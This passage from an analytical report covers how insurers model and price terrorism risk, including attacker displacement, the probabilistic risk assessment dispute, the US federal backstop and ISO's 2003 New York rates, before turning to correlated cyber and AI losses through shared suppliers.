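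The record is large enough for only a rough check. Suppose all 30 major plots that RMS counted in the decade after September 2001 had been aimed at two equally large groups of targets, and each target in one group had four times the utility of each target in the other. If the odds of choosing the higher-utility group were 2 to 1, it would receive about 20 of the plots, and if they were 8 to 1, about 27. Thirty plots would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases. But if the same plots were divided among several city tiers and a dozen types of target, most combinations would have one plot or none.

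### When protection moves an attack elsewhere

Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, uses the term "target substitution" for attackers' shift from protected targets to softer ones. After al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, the United States spent several hundred million dollars strengthening or relocating its embassies. In November 2003, terrorists in Istanbul examined the American embassy, which had moved to a fortified site, and made no plan to attack it. Bombers struck the British consulate and the local headquarters of the bank HSBC instead. Woo also cites the March 2004 bombing of Madrid's commuter trains, and reports that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, al-Qaeda's former chief of military operations, admitted to a strategy of seeking soft targets.

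Istanbul is the best evidence of the three that protection diverts attackers, because the attackers had considered a specific target that they then left alone. Madrid shows that attackers chose a soft target, but not that protection elsewhere had driven them to it. Woo also describes al-Qaeda's detailed surveillance of famous financial buildings in New York and Washington. Files found on a Pakistani engineer's computers in July 2004 included notes on the buildings' structural weaknesses and on how security varied over time. They show that al-Qaeda considered security when assessing targets, but not that protection had turned it away from any of them.

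Displacement affects an insurer differently depending on which buildings it covers. Suppose the owner of A hires ten guards in addition to the government's seven. An attack on A now has a 1-in-18 chance of success and an expected loss of $44m, so a group that sees the guards attacks B. If the government then moves two of its own guards from A to B, leaving 15 at A and 3 at B, the buildings are again equally rewarding targets, and the group returns to its odds of 4 to 1.

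| Insurer covers | Expected loss per attempt at first | After A's owner hires ten guards | After the government moves two guards to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | $80m | $0 | $40m |
| B only | $20m | $100m | $10m |
| Both | $100m | $100m | $50m |

An insurer that covers only A can give the owner a large discount for the new guards. An insurer that covers both buildings gains nothing from the guards at first, and would have to charge B's owner five times as much to pay for A's discount. B's owner, who has changed nothing, would probably switch to an insurer whose model ignored displacement. The new guards reduce the total loss only when the government responds to them.

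Woo expects commercial insurers to benefit from this process. He argues that if underwriters insist on strong security at the buildings they insure, the risk will gradually move from commercial property to public places such as railways. That would lower property insurers' losses but might not make people safer overall. The benefit to insurers also depends on commercial owners improving their security faster than everyone else.

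Some protection reduces the damage from an attack as well as the chance of one. In Jakarta in August 2003, a car bomb exploded about 25m short of the entrance to the Marriott hotel. Blast modelling suggests that the damage would have cost one and a half times as much if the bomb had exploded at the entrance. An insurer can use that calculation to give credit for a barrier that keeps vehicles at a distance, without knowing whether the barrier would also send attackers to another hotel.

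Attackers may also change how hard they try. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, a game-theory paper in which attackers choose their level of effort, finds that more defence can lead them to reduce it or to increase it to compensate. Shan and Zhuang (2013) allow for attackers who do not respond strategically at all. If half the groups in the example kept to the original odds of 4 to 1 regardless of the guards, the ten new guards at A would lower the average loss across both buildings from $100m to $78m, even if the government moved nobody. The discount A's owner deserves therefore depends on how many attackers pay attention to guards, and a count of past attacks gives little information about that.

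Mooney (2002), an economist at Guy Carpenter, argued in *Insurers Can Recalculate Terrorism Risk* that attackers' limited resources help insurers by making attacks on different buildings negatively correlated. He conceded that the simultaneous attacks on New York and Washington seemed to contradict this, and suggested that the effect might begin only at the third or fourth building. In the original example, an insurer of both A and B can lose at most $800m to a single team, but could lose $1bn to independent attacks. However, if each building has a 10% chance of destruction, ruling out a double loss lowers the standard deviation only from $247m to $241m, which would hardly change the risk load.

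### The dispute over fixed probabilities

The US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in November 2002, has to decide where to spend money on protection. It adopted a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear reactors. In its simplest form the method multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence:

Risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × loss if it succeeds

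Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, objected in 2008 that the formula leaves out correlations among its terms. Suppose building X has lax security half the time. During those periods the attack rate is 9% a year and 90% of attacks succeed. The rest of the time the rate is 1% and 10% succeed. The averages are 5% and 50%, so the formula gives a rate of 2.5% a year for successful attacks, while the true rate is 4.1%. Building Y has a constant attack rate of 6% and a constant success rate of 60%, which gives 3.6%. The formula therefore ranks Y as the building at greater risk, although X has more successful attacks. Attackers who wait for lax security create this kind of correlation. A catalogue that gives each successful attack its own rate can avoid the error, provided the developers did not obtain that rate by multiplying two averages.

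In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, criticised the department's bioterrorism assessment for treating terrorists' decisions as random events. It advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults. In 2010 a second committee accepted the three-part framework in principle but found the department's use of it seriously deficient in many cases. It considered the department's models of natural hazards close to the state of the art, largely because the department had extensive data to validate them.

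Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended probabilistic analysis in 2010. They argued that terrorism risk analysis was too new to rely on any single method, and that expected consequences were a useful first indicator of risk. They also claimed that conditioning a probability on present knowledge was fundamentally no different for terrorism than for natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011) used invented examples to dispute this last claim in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

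In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attackers learn the ranking and carry out the third attack, because the defender will have prepared for the top two and the bottom two seem unlikely to work. The ranking is then wrong because the attackers learned it, however skilled the experts were. In another example, the attackers trust the defender's assessment and attempt whatever it rates most likely to succeed, so any ranking would prove correct. Attackers' reactions to an assessment are a more serious problem for a government than for an insurer, since attackers can watch where the government posts its guards but seldom see an insurer's model.

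Brown and Cox then consider attackers who know more than the defender, even if the defender's analysis stays secret. In their example, a group can attack one of two ports. Both sides initially believe that an attack on port A has a 30% chance of working and an attack on port B 60%. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The government can defend one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures. If the group learns that both attacks would work, it chooses A.

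| Government's choice | The group learns nothing more | The group learns whether B would work | The group learns whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Defend B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Defend both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst who assumes that the group knows only what the government knows will predict an attack on B and advise defending it heavily. That advice is best only in the first column. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that option is defending both ports, with at most 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000.

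An insurer has a different problem, because it has to set a price and cannot move the guards. Suppose it covers $100m of property at each port, neither port has any defence, and a successful attack destroys the property. Its expected loss each time a group is ready to strike would be:

| Insurer covers | The group learns nothing more | The group learns whether B would work | The group learns whether each would work |
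|---|---|---|---|
| Port A only | $0 | $12m | $30m |
| Port B only | $60m | $60m | $42m |
| Both ports | $60m | $72m | $72m |

The fair price for port A alone could be anything from zero to $30m, depending on something the insurer cannot observe. For both ports together, the range is only $60m to $72m. An insurer that covers many likely targets is therefore much less exposed to errors about where attacks happen, and has more reason to worry about the overall attack rate. The total it charges can be roughly right even when its prices for individual owners are wrong, though competitors may then win the owners it overcharges.

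In the same example, letting the group investigate both ports reduces the chance of an attempt from 100% to 72%, because the group sometimes finds that neither attack would work and stays at home. But every attempt now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. This casts doubt on Brown and Cox's conclusion that the risk is lowest when the group can investigate both ports. An insurer that pays only for successful attacks is worse off when attackers are better informed.

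In another of their examples, past attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B 11%, so a defender would naturally strengthen protection against type A. But the attackers know that they sent mostly elite teams on type A attacks and mostly ordinary ones on type B.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 11 |
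| Ordinary | 5 of 100 | 100 of 1,000 |
| All | 505 of 1,100 | 110 of 1,011 |

Both kinds of team succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. If better protection against type A persuaded every team to switch to type B, and the success rates stayed the same, successful attacks would rise from 615 to about 1,030. A government that used the bottom row to allocate guards would therefore have made matters worse. An insurer could still use that row to price next year's policies, as long as neither side changed its behaviour. But if it offered a discount for protection against type A, it would have the same problem as the government, because it would need to know how attackers would respond to that protection.

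Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods based on such small examples would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their examples disprove the claim that an attacker's choices pose no special problem, but do not show how large the resulting errors are in practice.

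An analyst who does not know what the attackers have learned can still average over the possibilities. If the three columns for the ports are equally likely, the expected loss is $14m at port A and $54m at port B, and an insurer can charge those amounts. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information with decision trees, so much of the disagreement is about whether analysts do this or simply ask experts for a single probability of attack. Ezell later recommended a more interactive method, telling CFO in 2014 that a port operator could simulate its traffic, let one team attack the simulated port and another add security measures, and see how much each measure reduced the damage. Such an exercise can compare security measures and reveal overlooked forms of attack, but it does not produce the yearly rate that an insurer needs.

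Brown and Cox also argue that the federal backstop weakens infrastructure owners' incentive to make attacks harder, because it protects them from loss. However, the backstop reimburses insurers, and owners still have to buy cover. Owners would keep a financial reason to improve security if insurers charged less for well-protected buildings. To do that, an insurer must trust its model's estimate for each building as well as for the whole portfolio.

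## What insurers charged for terrorism cover

Before September 2001, American insurers normally covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost, according to the Congressional Research Service. The policies neither named terrorism nor excluded it, an arrangement known as silent cover. Because the cover had no separate price, estimates of attack rates or damage could not affect what insurers charged for it.

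After the September 2001 attacks, insurers and reinsurers began to exclude terrorism. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, writes that the cover "all but disappeared". Reinsurers had paid about two thirds of the losses from the attacks, so an insurer that kept selling cover after its reinsurer excluded terrorism would have had to pay the whole of the next loss itself. Lenders often want a building to be insured before they finance it, so Congress feared that construction and property sales would stall.

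### Why insurers withdrew

Doubt about the attack rate can prevent sales even when buyers and sellers behave sensibly. The worst attack on the five-building block used earlier would cost its insurer $470m. Suppose specialists put the yearly rate anywhere from 0.1% to 1%. An insurer that adds a risk load of one tenth of the standard deviation to the expected loss would need a premium of $2.0m a year at the lowest rate and $9.4m at the highest. If it had just paid claims from September 2001, it might insist on the higher figure. Owners who believed the lower rate would refuse to pay almost five times what they thought fair, and no sale would take place.

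Public policy may also have kept insurers away. American tax law lets an insurer deduct losses only after they happen, so it pays tax on money it sets aside for a future attack. An insurer that collected $4.7m a year towards the $470m loss would need 100 years to save the full amount without tax, and about 154 years if it paid tax at 35% (ignoring interest and expenses). State laws also required insurers to cover workers injured in terrorist attacks, which tied up capital that could have supported cover for buildings. Where a regulator accepted only past claims as grounds for a rate, an insurer with no terrorism claims could justify charging almost nothing.

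Tax and workers' compensation law did not stop insurers from providing terrorism cover free before September 2001, so it can't explain why that cover suddenly disappeared. A huge loss and new doubt about how often such losses would happen explain that better. Public policy does more to explain why no private market developed afterwards. Congress meant its 2002 law to last three years while insurers gathered data and built up capacity, but the Congressional Research Service sees little apparent success in developing a longer-term private solution. The law itself may be one reason, because insurers have little reason to buy private protection when the government provides some free.

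### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

The law that created the federal backstop, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002, works as follows under its current terms:

1. Insurers must offer terrorism cover in most commercial property and casualty lines, on terms that do not differ materially from the rest of the policy. The law does not set a price, and customers may refuse the offer.
2. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack and the industry's insured losses from certified attacks in that year exceed $200m, each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums in those lines for the previous year.
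3. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above its deductible.
4. Once insured losses reach $100bn in a year, the government pays nothing more, and neither do insurers that have met their deductibles.
5. The Treasury later recovers some or all of its payments through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover.

The deductible depends on an insurer's total premiums, so the backstop is worth more to some companies than to others. The table applies the deductible to the $470m attack. The last column assumes a yearly rate of 1% and a load of one tenth of the standard deviation, for an insurer with no other terrorism exposure.

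| Insurer's premiums in covered lines | Deductible | Government pays | Insurer pays | Price before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | $100m | $296m | $174m | $3.5m |
| $1bn | $200m | $216m | $254m | $5.1m |
| $2.5bn | $500m | $0 | $470m | $9.4m |

Even if all three insurers used the same model and assumed the same attack rate, the largest would need almost three times as much as the smallest. In practice, though, a larger company usually has more unrelated business to offset the risk, which lowers the load it needs.

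The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, so the premium for terrorism cover leaves out part of the cost of attacks. In the middle row, the government would pay $216m. The industry's loss would be far below the 2026 threshold of $58.7bn, so the Treasury would have to recover 140% of that payment, or about $302m, through a surcharge on premiums. The surcharge would be less than 0.1% of the $327bn of premiums in the covered lines in 2025, and the owners of the five buildings would pay very little of it.

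The backstop also shrinks without a vote in Congress, because insurers' deductibles rise with their premiums. The $58.7bn threshold is a three-year average of all insurers' combined deductibles. The threshold was $48.5bn in 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury.

The law expires on 31 December 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it by seven years and raise the minimum loss for certification (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension, until 2034, by unanimous consent on 28 September. The two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). At the end of September the chambers still had to agree on one text.

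### A model meets the regulators

In 2002 Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover but did not specify what to charge. ISO, which publishes loss costs, used the results of its subsidiary AIR's expert-based model to sort American cities into three tiers. New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco were in the top tier. Boston, Los Angeles, Houston and Seattle were in the second, and all other cities were in the third.

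Lyon's *Modelling the unthinkable* reports that Lawrence Mirel, Washington's insurance commissioner, considered attempts to model terrorism inherently unreliable because they used insufficient data to quantify human behaviour. New York's insurance superintendent, Gregory Serio, told a state assembly committee in January 2003 that the proposal was "deeply troubling". His department wanted loss experience, and Hays's *ISO Terror Risk Analysis Scored* quotes him as saying, "We don't allow modeling in New York."

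A demand for loss experience was hard to meet. New York's recent record contained little beyond the 1993 bombing and September 2001, which would dominate any average that included it. Serio himself warned that some rate proposals might rely on the maximum loss from the World Trade Center. Rejecting the model therefore did not give him a better estimate of the attack rate. Mirel's objection did not provide one either, since it applies equally to any other figure a regulator might approve, including zero.

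Other critics accepted that New York was at risk but objected that ISO's proposal gave the outlying parts of each top-tier city the same loss costs as the centre. Alexander Grannis, who chaired the assembly committee, pointed out that the Bronx had no "trophy" building and would be rated like Manhattan. This was mostly a complaint about ISO's tiers. AIR's model contained hundreds of thousands of separate targets, so it could have distinguished the Bronx from Wall Street, but ISO lost that detail when it put each city into a single tier.

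American International Group (AIG) also rejected the rates. Richard Thomas, its chief American underwriter, called AIR's analysis static and said terrorists would move on from targets they thought too hard to hit. He also objected that ISO treated every commercial building in the five boroughs as equally risky. AIG had a commercial interest in the second point, since pricing each building separately could win it the safer ones. ACE, an insurer based in Bermuda, said it was comfortable with ISO's rates in some cases and would depart from them in others.

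ISO reached agreement with both regulators in mid-February 2003. The filing capped increases at 25% for every class of property and every territory in New York State, according to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Dept., ISO Finalize Terrorism Loss Costs* (2003). It also replaced the single rate for each city with separate rates for different districts. Hays's *ISO Agrees On Rates For N.Y.C And D.C* gives the rates for Washington.

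| Location | Loss cost per $100 of insured value | Yearly loss cost for a $100m building |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan below 59th Street, commercial | 3 cents | $30,000 |
| Manhattan below 59th Street, residential | 1.8 cents | $18,000 |
| Manhattan above 59th Street and the other boroughs | 1.8 cents | $18,000 |
| Rest of New York State | 0.1 cents | $1,000 |
| Downtown Washington, commercial | 3 cents | $30,000 |
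| Rest of Washington | 1.8 cents | $18,000 |
| Farther from Washington | 0.5 cents | $5,000 |

(Both trade reports print the rate for the rest of New York State as ".001 cents", but Hays also gives it as $10 per $1m, which is a tenth of a cent per $100.)

Serio announced that he had rejected rate increases of 150%. At the hearing, he had instead used 150% to describe the gap between New York's rates and those of other cities. If the 150% and 25% figures have the same base, the regulator approved at most a sixth of the largest increase.

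The model's influence on these prices is clearest in their ranking, which kept central New York and Washington at the top. The dollar amounts look more like negotiated figures, because a model that estimated losses separately for the two cities would be unlikely to produce exactly 3 cents for both centres and exactly 1.8 cents for both surrounding areas.

A loss cost of 3 cents per $100 is enough to cover the total destruction of a building about once in 3,300 years. If all five owners on the block paid it, the insurer would collect $186,000 a year, enough to cover the $470m attack about once in 2,500 years. If Manhattan below 59th Street contained 100 such blocks, each equally likely to be attacked, the same loss cost would cover an attack on one of them about every 25 years. The implied attack rate would be higher if ISO had already subtracted what the government would pay.

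### From a loss cost to a premium

Insurers still had to add a risk load and expenses to ISO's figures. RMS's white paper appears to imply that the standard deviation of yearly terrorism losses is almost six times their average. If so, a risk load of 10% of the standard deviation adds about 60% to the expected loss. For the commercial building in lower Manhattan, that raises 3 cents per $100 to 4.8 cents. If expenses are a fifth of the premium, the owner pays 6 cents per $100, or $60,000 a year. With a risk load of 20% of the standard deviation, the owner would pay about $82,500.

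North Carolina's hurricane pools have a standard deviation of about three and a half times their average loss. Adding the same load of one-tenth of the standard deviation would raise a 3-cent hurricane loss cost to only about 4 cents. Terrorism cover therefore costs more than hurricane cover with the same expected loss, even if insurers trust both models equally.

RMS's ratio describes losses spread over many places. The load for a concentrated insurer is much larger, so it could accept the same modelled losses for the five-building block as a diversified insurer and still quote a very different price. If the block were its only terrorism exposure, its expected loss would be $186,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about $9.4m. A load of one tenth of the standard deviation would bring its price to about 18 cents per $100 before expenses, nearly four times the 4.8 cents that the RMS ratio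 gives.

### What customers pay and buy

Insurers sell most American terrorism cover as part of policies that also cover other perils. Where they charged for it, the charge averaged between 2.3% and 2.8% of the policy's premium from 2023 to 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury. They made no separate charge on policies that accounted for about 31% of premiums. The law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover openly and disclose what they charge for it, so this is not a return to silent cover.

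Organisations that insurers regard as likely targets often buy a standalone policy, which covers only terrorism. The table shows the average price per $1m of policy limits for cover that qualifies for the backstop.

| Type of cover | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a wider policy | $23 | $25 | $27 |
| Standalone | $582 | $533 | $554 |

Standalone terrorism cover cost about 20 times as much in 2025 as cover included in a wider policy. ISO's 2003 loss costs were $300 per $1m of property value in lower Manhattan and $10 in the rest of New York State. The average 2025 price in a wider policy was closer to the $10 figure, which is plausible for a national average because 68% of the property covered under the program that year was outside the 26 metropolitan areas that the Treasury tracks. The comparison is rough, since the Treasury's prices include expenses and liability cover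 and use policy limits instead of property values.

Insurers earned about $4.7bn in terrorism premiums in 2025, including $0.7bn at captive insurers. The Congressional Research Service cites a Treasury estimate of $68.3bn for 2003 through 2023. Adding 2024 and 2025 brings the total to about $77bn, more than the roughly $60bn that the September 2001 attacks cost in current dollars. Insurers have not yet had to pay for a certified attack.

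That record does not prove that the cover was overpriced. If an attack costing $60bn happened once every 50 years, the average loss would be $1.2bn a year, a quarter of the premiums earned in 2025. If one happened every 15 years, the average would be $4bn a year, leaving little of the premiums for expenses or capital. The lack of such an attack since 2002 makes the higher rate less likely but doesn't rule it out. The government would also pay part of such a loss, and much of the property destroyed might have no terrorism cover.

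The share of customers who buy terrorism cover, called the take-up rate, rose from 27% of policies in 2003 to about 60% by 2006. In 2025 it was 76% by number of policies, 56% by premium and 41% by property limits, excluding workers' compensation and captives. The gap between 76% and 41% suggests that owners of large properties decline the cover more often than small businesses, although large properties are more attractive targets. Some large owners may have covered themselves through captives instead.

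Differences in take-up between places also do not match differences in the threat. Take-up by premium was 70% in West Virginia, 58% in New York State and 40% in Florida. By property limits, it was 50% in the 26 metropolitan areas in 2025 and 52% elsewhere, and it was also lower in the metropolitan areas in the two previous years, although the U.S. Treasury suggests in its conclusion that take-up may be higher there.

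Some figures changed so sharply in one year that a revised view of terrorism is unlikely to be the cause. Between 2024 and 2025, take-up fell from 51% to 41% when measured by property limits but rose from 59% to 77% when measured by liability limits. Terrorism premiums grew by 29% at larger domestic insurers and fell by 42% at small insurers. The Treasury suggests that general conditions in insurance markets, or purchasing decisions it cannot observe, may explain the decline in take-up. Changes in how insurers report their data could also explain some of these changes.

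### The charge for workers' compensation

Every workers' compensation policy covers terrorism because insurers cannot exclude it. Insurers collected about $1.1bn for this cover in 2025, or 1.6% of all workers' compensation premiums. Where insurers charged for it, the charge ranged from 0.3% of the premium in Vermont to 19% in the District of Columbia.

Workers' compensation premiums depend on payroll. Suppose an employer in Vermont and another in Washington each have a payroll of $10m and pay $1 per $100 of payroll for their whole policy. Terrorism cover would cost the Vermont employer $300 a year, or 0.3% of its premium, and the Washington employer $19,000, or 19%.

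The link from model to premium is more direct in workers' compensation than in ISO's property rates. The National Council on Compensation Insurance, which prepares loss costs for many states, told the U.S. Treasury that terrorism rates are based at least partly on catastrophe models. It also said that these loss costs account for the backstop, so the Treasury infers that rates would probably be higher without it.

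Models matter more in workers' compensation partly because of the ban on exclusions. A property insurer that distrusts its model can exclude a nuclear attack where state law allows it, or set a low limit on the policy. A workers' compensation insurer can do neither. It can choose which employers to insure, but once it accepts one, it needs a figure for the terrorism charge, however uncertain.

The charges do not seem to have driven insurers out of the market. Employers that no insurer will accept voluntarily must use a state's residual market, where cover usually costs more. The residual market's share of premiums stayed between 4% and 6% from 2007 to 2024.

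### Location, fame and security

ISO's agreed rates varied with a building's location and whether people lived there, but not with its guards, barriers or structural strength. Two office towers on the same street had the same loss cost per $100 even if one had a guarded entrance and the other an open garage. Thomas of AIG had identified this weakness, and the agreement fixed only the geographic part of it.

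Standalone policies have much higher prices, which suggests that insurers distinguish among individual buildings when they sell this cover. But those prices could reflect a building's fame, its central location or a poorly secured entrance. The Treasury breaks down its price data by line of insurance, place and industry, but not by security, so the data can't show which of these factors insurers charge for.

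Even a fair discount would usually be small. The blast modelling of the Jakarta hotel bombing implies that a barrier keeping the bomb away from the entrance would have reduced the loss by a third. The table applies a one-third discount to the premium for a $100m building in the United States, at the three prices given earlier.

| Price that the owner pays | Yearly charge | Discount of one third |
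|---|---|---|
| National average in a wider policy, 2025 | $2,700 | $900 |
| ISO's loss cost for lower Manhattan, 2003 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| National average for standalone cover, 2025 | $55,400 | $18,500 |

None of these discounts would pay for a full-time guard, and an owner whose insurer makes no separate charge for terrorism saves nothing. An owner may still install the barrier to protect tenants and staff, but the effect on the premium is little incentive. The insurer also has little reason to inspect the building, because an engineer's visit could cost more than a year's charge for terrorism. A model that accurately separated safe buildings from unsafe ones would have the most effect on standalone policies, which account for less than a fifth of terrorism premiums.

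### Separating the influences on price

Aon, a broker that supports renewing the backstop, told the U.S. Treasury that property terrorism prices had fallen by about 80% since the program began. Aon credits the program, but the quiet record since 2002 also lowered reasonable estimates of the attack rate. For the underwriter who began undecided between yearly rates of 1% and 10%, that record cut the expected loss by nearly two thirds. For the insurer with $1bn of premiums in the earlier table, the backstop cuts the remaining loss by another 46%. Together, the two effects reduce the insurer's expected loss by 81%, close to the fall in prices Aon reported, even before any competitor cuts its price. Different starting beliefs would change how much of the reduction comes from each effect, so the 80% fall alone doesn't show how much the backstop lowered prices.

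A "non-certified" standalone policy falls outside the federal backstop program. It pays whether or not the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack, and the government reimburses none of the payout. In 2025 such policies cost $54,731 on average, 22% more than standalone policies within the program. Captives sold only 280 policies within the program, but these raised its average because they cost $1.6m each on average. Without captives the gap is larger, with averages of about $37,400 outside the program and $13,300 within it.

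The government's share of losses may account for some of that difference. But policies outside the program also cover a wider range of attacks, and the Treasury does not know how much cover they provide. Limits three times as high could make them cost almost three times as much, even if the backstop had no effect on price.

Better evidence of the backstop's effect comes from periods when its future was in doubt. A coalition of policyholders told the Treasury that when Congress left an earlier renewal until the final year, insurers issued policies with "springing exclusions", which would cancel terrorism cover if the law expired. A deadline in Congress does not make attackers more active or change a model's catalogue, so the insurers were most likely responding to the possible loss of federal money. This evidence concerns the supply of cover, not its price. The law lapsed for 12 days in January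 2015, but few policies would have come up for renewal in that time.

New York regulators capped price increases and secured lower rates for the outer boroughs. State laws kept terrorism cover in every workers' compensation policy. The duty to offer cover is weaker than it appears because, as Aon observed, property insurers can avoid providing it by quoting prices that buyers won't accept.

Competition can also lead insurers to charge less for terrorism cover than a model implies. ACE and AIG did not have to follow ISO's loss costs, and either could charge less if it wanted a customer's other business. On the average building, where the terrorism charge is $27 per $1m, an insurer loses little by waiving it compared with losing the whole policy. An insurer that charges nothing for terrorism cover may respond to a higher modelled loss by raising the price of the whole policy, or by refusing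 to insure additional property in the same few streets.

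## How cyber and AI losses spread through shared suppliers

An insurer can limit its terrorism losses by covering fewer buildings on the same few streets. Spreading policies across locations does not help when customers share a supplier. If a law firm in Boston, a clinic in Leeds and a retailer in Osaka all keep their records with one cloud provider, all three can lose income on the same day if it fails. In the U.S. Treasury's 2026 exercise, cyber policies accounted for most of the loss for this reason. Businesses that build on the same few AI models could similarly suffer losses together.

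### A thousand firms and one supplier

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1m loss. The insurer's average loss is $10m a year, whatever causes the losses. If the losses are independent, about ten firms claim in a typical year, and more than 21 claim in fewer than one year in 1,000. But if every loss comes from the failure of one supplier that stops all 1,000 firms, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other.

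| Cause of the losses | Average loss | Standard deviation | 1-in-1,000-year loss | Price before expenses, with a load of one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated failures | $10m | $3.1m | $21m | $10.3m |
| Ten suppliers, each serving 100 firms | $10m | $31.5m | $200m | $13.1m |
| One supplier serving all 1,000 firms | $10m | $99.5m | $1,000m | $20.0m |

The insurer in the bottom row has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, so its own claims record would be a poor guide to its risk. Selling to customers in more countries and industries would not spread the risk if the new customers used the same supplier as its existing ones.

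### Inside a cyber catastrophe model

A cyber catastrophe model has the same parts as a hurricane model, but it needs a list of each firm's suppliers as well as the firm's address.

1. The modeller maps each insured firm to the suppliers it depends on, such as cloud hosts, payment processors and makers of widely used software.
2. The event catalogue lists supplier outages and mass attacks, each with a yearly rate. A mass attack might exploit one flaw in every firm that runs the same program.
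3. For each event, the model estimates how many of the exposed firms stop working, and for how long. Backups, and the speed at which firms install security fixes, reduce these numbers.
4. The model then applies the policy terms. Cover for lost income often starts only after a waiting period of several hours, and a limit caps the payment.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 firms use the same cloud provider, and each loses $50,000 for every hour it cannot work. Each policy has a ten-hour waiting period and a $1m limit. The table shows what the insurer would pay after one outage, depending on how long it lasts and how many of the 400 have no working backup.

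| Length of outage | Payment per affected firm | Total if 30% stop working | Total if 60% stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $100,000 | $12m | $24m |
| 24 hours | $700,000 | $84m | $168m |
| 48 hours | $1m | $120m | $240m |

The highest total is 20 times the lowest, although every cell uses the same supplier map and policies. Doubling the outage from 12 to 24 hours multiplies the loss by seven, because most of the first 12 hours fall within the waiting period. Two modelling firms could therefore agree on who uses the provider and still produce very different losses, even before estimating how often such outages happen. Hurricane modellers disagree about familiar storms despite decades of claims, and cyber modellers, who have a shorter claims record, have less reason to agree.

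Mass attacks are harder to model than outages. When a cloud provider repairs a fault, most of its customers recover at about the same time, but after a malware attack each firm has to rebuild its own systems. Attackers also choose their targets, so the adversary models used for terrorism are relevant, and modelers again have to estimate what attackers know.

### What large events changed

The NotPetya malware of 2017 exposed a weakness in the last step of the model, which applies the policy terms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of silent cyber cover to that attack, because cyber losses fell on policies written without cyber risk in mind. Even a perfect simulation of the malware would have understated insurers' losses if it had applied only to cyber policies. After the attack, Lloyd's of London told insurers to include or exclude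 cyber losses explicitly in their property reinsurance treaties by 2020.

In 2019, cyber insurers' losses came from many separate attacks with common causes. Criminals had begun to rent out ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and researchers had disclosed a serious Windows flaw called BlueKeep. According to CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), American cyber insurers' loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) rose by 30 percentage points on average. CyberCube, which sells cyber catastrophe models, says the industry recognised the full effect only in early 2020, when companies published their annual results. A catalogue of only single large events would have missed this kind of loss.

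In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, not an attack, crashed computers at businesses around the world. American losses came to tens of billions of dollars, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The report, led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, also estimates that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses. If that share applied to a $20bn outage, insurers would have paid between $200m and $2bn, so a modeller has to compare a prediction with the insured loss, not the much larger economic loss.

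Providers of capital have only partly accepted cyber risk. Trout and colleagues report that insurers pass about half of all cyber premiums to reinsurers, and that the market relies increasingly on supplier maps and catastrophe scenarios. Reinsurers therefore carry much of the risk, but they can do so without trusting the models if they set strict limits and charge high prices. Insurers may also pass on so much because they do not trust their own estimates enough to keep the business.

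Investors in catastrophe bonds lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, so they need an estimate of its probability. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, partly because of the cost to the issuer, which must hold the full amount of cover in a trust from the start.

### What Claude Mythos could change

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public at first and gave selected technology and security firms access so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. CyberCube considered what the news meant for insurers, asking how wrong a price could become in the 12 months before the insurer can change it.

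The figures below, from CyberCube's model, compare an insurer's loss ratio for the year with its plan. The last column is for a hypothetical insurer that collects $100m in premiums and expects to pay $60m in claims and $30m in expenses.

| Rise in loss ratio above plan | Chance in one year, according to CyberCube | Result for the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $10m profit |
| 10 points | 25% | No profit |
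| 20 points | 10% | $10m loss |
| 30 points | Low single digits | $20m loss |

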